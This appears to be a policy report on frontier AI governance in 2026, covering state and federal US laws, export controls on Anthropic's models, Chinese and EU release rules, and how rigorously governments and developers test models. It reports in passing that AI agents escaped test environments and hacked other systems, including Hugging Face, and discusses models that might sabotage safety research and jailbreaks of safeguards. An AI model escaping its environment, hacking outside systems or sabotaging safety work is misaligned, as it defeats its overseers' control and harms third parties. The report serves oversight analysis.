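Some public scrutiny happened anyway. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack and let outside researchers investigate, on condition that they didn't examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information from OpenAI, citing possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy law, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Older, general laws may therefore cover some conduct that the new ones miss.

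It is hard to tell whether companies are obeying the rest of SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised account of incidents isn't due until January 2027.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face hack, but perhaps not a model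 that sabotaged safety research inside OpenAI.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties, would do more than check companies against their own promises. It came out of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

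The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's basic duty to write, follow and publish a framework. But a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Developers would also need a yearly audit from someone with no financial stake in them. The act's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face hack would probably qualify.

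The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would face a further check. A federally licensed private organisation would assess whether their safeguards were adequate, which no state law requires. The organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient fix. This risk would give it a reason to be strict that an auditor who only checks compliance doesn't have.

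Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, this would allow a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage if its expected benefits exceeded $10 billion. The developer and its customers might receive most of those benefits while other people bore the risk.

The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power. Covering those models would require a lower threshold, which only Congress could set.

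The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in September, when Mission Local reported that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports, giving states some part in federal oversight. It is harder to decide whether a federal law should replace state laws, as the separate Senate draft and OpenAI's blueprint propose. A weak federal law that did so could stop California from closing the gap in its own rules.

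ARI therefore argues that Congress should override state laws only if it sets binding standards for safety itself, and then only on the specific matters the federal law covers. It also opposes protecting compliant companies from state lawsuits.

### When a private practice becomes law

Safety frameworks were easier to write into law because several large developers already published them, complying required little of those developers, and legislatures had a text to adopt. California could draw on the companies' documents, and the next two states could draw on California's law.

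The failure of SB 1047 suggests that the expense of compliance matters most among these conditions. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, companies had already agreed in Seoul not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. A text was also ready, since the legislature had passed the bill. But obeying the ban could have been very expensive, because a court could have disagreed with the developer about which risks were unreasonable.

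Newsom objected that the bill focused on model size and ignored how people used the models, so his veto alone doesn't prove that cost was the reason. But SB 53 left the ban out, and New York removed a similar one when it amended the RAISE Act. CSIS found that the newer state bills also all omit SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

Audits test the first condition. Few developers had independent audits of their frameworks, and both California and New York dropped the requirement. *Show Your Work* reports that New York dropped its requirement during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Illinois then required audits even though they still weren't common practice. It also faced fierce lobbying, but Anthropic and OpenAI didn't join in. Lawmakers can therefore get ahead of common practice if the largest developers don't resist. Illinois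 also kept the cost down by delaying audits until 2028 and checking companies only against their own promises.

All these cases fit the view that developers' practices become law when they place little burden on the leading developers. Even the EU fits, because signatories must hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable but decide for themselves what risk they will accept. The evidence for this is limited, because the three states were partly copying one another and can't count as three separate tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) describes voluntary rules as a possible foundation for binding ones, but warns against letting them substitute for enforceable law indefinitely.

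OpenAI's request to California offers a test of this explanation. OpenAI already monitors its models during development and has suggested wording for the law. If cost to the leading developers is what matters, California should find it fairly easy to require such monitoring once Anthropic and Google do it too, but much harder to specify what a developer must do when the monitoring shows that a valuable model is unsafe.

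## When governments decide on release

None of the state laws on safety frameworks lets an official block a release. In June 2026, the US government took one model off the market using an export-control law from 2018, and delayed another simply by asking. China and the European Union have laws written for this purpose, which work quite differently.

### From Mythos to the June executive order

The American episode began with steps that no law required Anthropic to take. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to release the model to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic gave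 access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before other developers had similar models.

Some US officials wanted a formal check and publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before a developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that President Trump called off the signing that month because he didn't want to hinder the American lead over China.

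Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, with the period cut to 30 days. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review along these lines:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
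2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose together which partners get the model early.

The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. So although the order created no licence, an agency could still use an existing power to much the same effect, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

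### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world.

An export licence controls who may receive a technology, whereas a deployment licence controls whether a developer may release it at all. The difference hardly mattered here, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and so switched off both models for everyone.

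Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something that didn't previously require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly often, usually to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, and doesn't publish them. They take effect at once, without public consultation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed this letter either, and that no such review was required.

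The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found three things about their use here that were new:

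- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export, and industry had relied on that advice.
- The second power concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export law applies most clearly to model weights, but ordinary users never receive them, so controlling the weights wouldn't have restricted public use. The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers, such as code for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers.

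Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the jailbreak as a narrow trick that turned up a few minor flaws. In its tests, many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names those models, including the company's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

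If Anthropic is right, the ban took away little that an attacker couldn't have found elsewhere. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Kessler told the committee that Commerce had acted on "our evaluation of the risks" rather than on a phone call, and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without a published evaluation.

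On 26 June Commerce let a group of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags ordinary coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable resumed the next day.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June came with conditions. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on how it releases these models and future ones. A dispute over one jailbreak had thus given the government a say in the release of models that Anthropic hadn't yet built. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

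### OpenAI's request and the unpublished framework

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit the model to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave access to around 20 companies, and the government approved each one, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported.

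CAISI then ran more tests while the company's executives met officials. The government approved the release on 7 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI had been more critical when it launched the preview, writing that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

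OpenAI described the government's message as a request and cited no law requiring it to comply, but it had good reason to do so. It lost 13 days of general sales by complying, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19. Counting only lost days, waiting 13 days to avoid a 19-day shutdown makes sense if the chance of a shutdown is above 68%. But on 26 June nobody knew when the ban on Fable would end. If OpenAI had feared a 90-day ban, a 15% chance of one would have justified the wait.

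By 1 August, officials had finished the review framework that the June order called for. The White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework concerns models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials showed it to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

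The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to see the framework. In September the government sent it 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, which Marcus (2026) reproduced in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government then agreed to a process for producing records but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether a developer that used it could also share a model with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The second question affects safety directly, because Britain's AI Security Institute was among the outside groups that tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

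The government's legal footing changed from step to step:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | None, since the company chose to |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | The president's authority over federal agencies, with no duty on developers |
| 12 June | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The 2018 export-control act and its regulations |
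| 26 June | Approved US organisations regain Mythos 5 | The same |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | None cited |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | The same export powers, which it can use again |
| 7 July | Officials clear GPT-5.6 | None cited |
| 1 August | Officials complete the framework | Executive Order 14409, and voluntary |

Much less is public about how officials handled later models. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 reached the public in September. In June, Anthropic had promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, provide the safeguards for testing, and assign engineers to help. But without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether officials approved these later models, only commented on them, or let the 30 days run out.

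### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though it accepts that no single step does. The government sets the standard, chooses who gets a model early and decides when the public may have it. The Center is a liberal think tank, but Ball, who favours market adoption, had reached much the same view in June. Conner wrote both the Center's article and the October list of open questions, so the two represent one person's view.

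The administration says that companies cooperate voluntarily and that the export controls were a last resort against one that wouldn't. Kessler told the House committee that the June order was the current framework and that more regulation doesn't mean more national security. But when a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That answer contradicts the claim that taking part is simply voluntary.

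Commerce acted on Fable after the release, so its power was closer to one of withdrawal. GPT-5.6 is the better example of licensing in practice because OpenAI waited for approval, although it had no legal duty to do so. A bolder company could release a model without asking and challenge Commerce to send a letter. Informal licensing of this kind therefore restrains the developers most anxious about the government, who may not be the ones with the most dangerous models.

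#### Favouritism and secrecy

Anthropic was already in a long fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and after the fact, and suspected that the aim was to hurt a company the administration disliked.

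The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this suspicion, since officials also held back a company they were on better terms with. It doesn't remove the suspicion, because OpenAI got a private request and kept a limited launch, while Anthropic had to pull products that people were already using. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody can check. Officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while its competitor's went on sale.

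Secrecy also favours large developers that act in good faith. A company that has read the framework can prepare for the review while it is still training a model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right made a version of this argument in a letter to the White House.

The government has reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published hacking test would let developers train their models for it, and might show adversaries what the NSA worries about. Those reasons don't apply to the rules that set which companies must take part, how long the review lasts, who decides and how a developer can object.

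Critics have proposed several remedies, which vary in how much they ask of Congress:

- **Public guidance.** Just Security suggests that Commerce explain the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to face the same treatment.
- **A published technical threshold.** Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could list the abilities that concern it in an existing category for newly controlled technologies, so that every developer would face the same rule.
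- **Safeguards on any order.** The Center for American Progress wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn a restriction. It would give the executive a power to restrict models, but only temporarily.
- **A statute.** Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Amodei had proposed a power to block models, with protections against favouritism, days before the letter arrived.

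Commerce could adopt the first two at once, and they would deal with most of the secrecy. Favouritism is harder to prevent without courts. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, which makes them difficult to challenge. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued anyway, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Just Security warns that an administration unwilling to consider broader safety rules may be left with only private letters.

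### Two systems with a statute behind them

China has required permission before launch since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is officially a filing but works as a licence in practice, because regulators examine the application and test the model, and the company waits for their acceptance before opening the service to the public.

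The pass marks are public. A technical document of February 2024, Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, lists 31 risks. They include inciting subversion and other breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The company tests its own service against them before it applies:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
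|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

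The third test is a sensible addition because a model that refused everything would pass the second. The first test uses a sample large enough to distinguish services just above the pass mark from those just below it. A service that gives unacceptable answers to 8% of questions would pass about 99% of the time, while one that gives them to 12% would pass about 3% of the time.

These pass marks suit offensive or politically forbidden speech, where each bad answer does limited harm, but they would be far too loose for weapons. If a model has a 95% chance of refusing each dangerous request, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer. The document tells companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

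The Cyberspace Administration announced that it had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, and the total passed 700 a year later. A licensing office can evidently handle hundreds of applications, at least when the test is standardised and the applicant does most of the testing. The figures are weaker evidence that a government could review as many models for dangerous capabilities, because each new model may need new tests.

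In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act lets a developer release a model without asking permission, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to intervene after release. The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel, it can evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. It can then require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, it may hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding.

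This last step resembles what happened to Anthropic in June, when the company made promises and the government dropped its restrictions. But the Act sets out in advance what developers must do and what the Commission may do, and a developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

The Commission had used none of its strongest powers by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Those cases would test the Act's scope, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

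| | United States, summer 2026 | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed before release? | Not in law, but OpenAI waited for it | Yes, for services open to the public | No |
| What officials look at | Mainly hacking abilities | Mainly content | Compliance and systemic risk |
| Is the standard public? | No | Yes, including pass marks | Yes, though it leaves the limits to developers |
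| What if officials do nothing? | The developer can release | The service can't open | The model stays on sale |

Of the three systems, only China's is a full deployment licence, and it also tests the least for catastrophic risks.

### When permission overrides private practice

Governments have let developers decide on nearly all releases. The American exceptions suggest three conditions under which officials take over.

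One trigger for government control over release is a visible shock. Mythos exposed flaws that had survived for decades, a danger officials could grasp more easily than a score on a biology test. China's regulator also acted after a surprise, publishing the first draft of its rules in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Officials also need a legal power that they can use immediately. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the White House's plan for a new regulator later stalled, but the export-control act was already in force. Commerce wanted a jailbreak fixed, but it used a ban on foreigners because that was the power the act gave it.

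The last condition is that the state can judge the risk better than the developer. The NSA knows which foreign services are looking for new ways to attack American networks, and which systems are hardest to defend. Shavell's case for regulation is strongest when the regulator has such information. The June order follows the same logic, because only hacking abilities make a model "covered". China's regulator likewise claims special authority over what counts as forbidden speech.

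Governments have relevant intelligence on biology too, but no model's biological capabilities had alarmed officials the way Mythos did, and the order left biology out. Developers still use their own thresholds to decide what to do with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The attack on Hugging Face in July fits this pattern less well. It was a shock and involved hacking, but OpenAI's models had escaped during an internal test, and export law governs who receives a technology, not how an American company runs experiments on its own computers. OpenAI paused some of its training in August without a government order. All of this evidence comes from very few cases. The two American interventions came from the same administration within a month, and the second might not have worked without the first.

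Even when officials took over decisions about who got the models and when, they borrowed heavily from the companies, which still supplied the safeguards. The order's "trusted partners" resemble the group Anthropic had assembled for Mythos Preview two months earlier, and OpenAI's limited preview followed the same pattern. Commerce ended the ban on Fable after Anthropic built a better classifier.

The ban also pushed companies towards a common standard. Anthropic had complained that nobody agreed on how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score a jailbreak on four questions:

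1. How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
2. For how many kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can others find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same. In June the companies gained an incentive to agree, since any of them could be the next to receive a letter. Farrell and Simcoe predict this effect when negotiating parties expect an outsider to step in. The companies might also write a scale on which few jailbreaks count as serious.

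### What a gate at release misses

#### Open-weight models and foreign developers

No official can recall a model once its weights are public, and export controls have so far not addressed this. *The open-weight paradox* points out that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration then dropped the whole rule.

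The strongest open-weight models come from China, and most of them fall outside the American review because a Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer a model to the NSA. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even among American companies, a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short. China's own release rules cover services for the public inside China, but not weights that someone downloads in another country.

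The EU's AI Act goes further. It covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, even one based elsewhere, and its duties for the most capable models also apply to those with open weights. But the Commission can enforce the Act only within the EU market, so an attacker elsewhere could still use a model that European companies are barred from using.

Government control over releases can push users towards models it doesn't cover. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to an article in Lawfare. The article argues that suddenly losing an American model shows foreign governments and businesses the risk of depending on one. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often look for the cheapest, so its figures probably overstate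 the Chinese share of the whole market. Most of the rise came before the June ban or had other causes, such as price.

A review before release can still be useful. Project Glasswing rested on the idea that defenders can repair their software while only one company has the dangerous model. A review can protect that head start, but only while the best closed model stays ahead of the best open one. If the lead is six months, a year-long delay offers no protection in its last six months.

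#### Use inside the company

A check on the day of release comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The three governments mostly don't regulate internal use. China's measures exclude companies that don't offer a service to the public. Europe exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests from which agents escaped. The American order lets developers ask the government about models still under development, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release.

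Only the June letter restricted access to models inside a company, and it did so clumsily. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models but not its American ones. Rozenshtein observed that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Strict control of releases could widen this gap. If a developer needs permission to sell a model but not to use it, a refusal costs it revenue but doesn't affect its research. It can keep the model for its own work, as Anthropic did with Model 2. A company that kept all its frontier models internal would never need permission, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating that option by November.

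## How rigorous evaluation has been under each arrangement

An official who can block a model and a company that decides for itself both have to find out whether the model is dangerous. Rigour is easy to claim, so this section breaks it into parts that an outsider can check. The grades below are judgements based on public evidence.

| Part of rigour | What to check | Leading developers | UK government | US government |
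|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Which dangers do the tests cover? | Mixed | Strong | Mixed |
| Elicitation | How hard did testers try to bring out the model's full ability? | Mixed | Strong | Unknown |
| Time and access | How long did testers have, and could they switch safeguards off? | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| Independence | Can the developer or a politician influence the result? | Weak | Mixed | Weak |
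| Link to a decision | Does a bad result have a stated consequence? | Mixed | Weak | Weak |
| Publication | Can outsiders see the method and the result? | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| Revision | Do the tests change as models improve? | Strong | Strong | Unknown |

Developers have the best access to their models and the least independence. The UK's testers publish the most but can't stop a release.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

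Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% if it covered it moderately well, and 100% if its coverage was exemplary. Saying that a company "will" do something scored higher than saying it "may consider" it. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them.

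Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, slightly more than in an earlier version of the study. The four groups of criteria, which count equally, differ a good deal:

| Group of criteria | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out which risks exist | 16% | 47% |
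| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |

The best combined score is highest for governance, possibly because companies can copy good governance from other industries. It is lowest for analysis, which covers how much risk a company accepts and which test results should worry it. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, so their tests mostly cover known dangers.

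The researchers deliberately chose demanding criteria, so the low scores don't prove that the companies are reckless. They also graded documents rather than conduct. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which uses a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company could even score well for having thresholds that were far too high to catch anything. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

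xAI shows how far documents and conduct can diverge. It promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a system card. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version that August.

### How developers test in practice

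The best system cards are much more informative than these scores suggest. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, gives enough detail for an outsider to check whether the model passed the threshold in each biology test, but it can't show what OpenAI would have found if it had tested the model harder.

A test's result can depend heavily on how much effort the testers make. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that people who wrote inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards still succeeded about half the time if they had ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. Two testers could then report success rates of 7% and 50% for the same model because one allowed a single try and the other allowed ten.

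Computing power makes a similar difference. An AI agent that works on a task for longer can try more approaches, but most tests cap how much computing power it may use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that raising those caps changed the measured ability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A test score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes the cap. Attackers with more money than the tester could get the model to do harder tasks than it managed in the test.

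Developers are well placed to test their own models. They can run a model for as long as they like, switch off its safeguards and train special versions for testing. Outside testers usually get a few weeks. SecureBio took 18 days from first access to its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the report covered only biology.

Evaluation results sometimes change what a company releases, as SecureBio's did for GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's own did for GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases OpenAI decided how to respond only after seeing the results, so nobody outside the company could have predicted what a bad result would lead to.

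Independence inside the companies is also weak. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive post responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Internal auditors still work for the company, but they can at least report problems with a model they neither built nor need to sell.

### Two government testers

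The British and American governments both test models before release, by agreement with developers. Their testing programs began with similar aims in 2023 but now differ greatly in funding and openness.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million or $15 million |
| People | More than 100 technical staff | No permanent head since July 2026 |
| Access | Before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Before and after release |
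| Model assessments published in 2026 | American and Chinese models | Chinese models |

The British figures come from UK AISI, which also has priority access to publicly funded computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, while the think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million. By either figure, the United States spends much less than Britain on testing, although most of the leading developers are American.

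#### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its tests cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, whether models would sabotage safety research, and whether companies could detect such sabotage. Most developers' frameworks cover a narrower range of risks.

The institute combines several kinds of test. For hacking, it tests a model's individual skills with 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, then uses simulated attacks that need many steps to test whether the model can combine those skills. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

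Testers at the institute also attack safeguards. They got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but one model took about 40 times longer to break than an earlier one, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A pass-or-fail test would have hidden this improvement. The result is an encouraging sign of progress, but it is less reassuring about current protection because 40 times longer could still be only a few hours.

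The institute doesn't depend on developers for money, but it does depend on them for early access to their models. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and with Microsoft in May 2026. Because a company could stop cooperating, the institute has some reason to avoid embarrassing it. It has still published unflattering findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Its greatest weakness is that developers remain free to release a model whatever the institute finds.

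#### What CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI's access to models improved in 2026, but less of what it finds reaches the public. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*).

By the end of June there were reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to allow publication where possible. The senator argued partly on commercial grounds, saying that CAISI's research helps American companies that build models and tests. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing research.

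The stop wasn't complete. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists several assessments from 2026, including one of a model that came out in August, but all of them are of Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models at hacking. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI had published joint tests of American models. So outsiders can now check the US government's findings about Chinese models more easily than its findings about the models Americans use most.

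CAISI's independence has weakened too. The Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it, and the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Supporters told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Closer ties could also make it harder for CAISI to publish a finding that embarrassed the president or a company the president favoured.

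Even good testing may not affect the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced it offline in June, but that its evaluation had little influence. The article attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, but Commerce says it acted on its evaluation of the risks.

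#### A classified test and a 30-day window

The June executive order created a separate, classified test of hacking abilities. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass.

The drawback of classified testing is that fewer people can find mistakes. If a classified test accidentally gave away answers, as the label in one of OpenAI's biology tests did, only a small group of officials could notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation.

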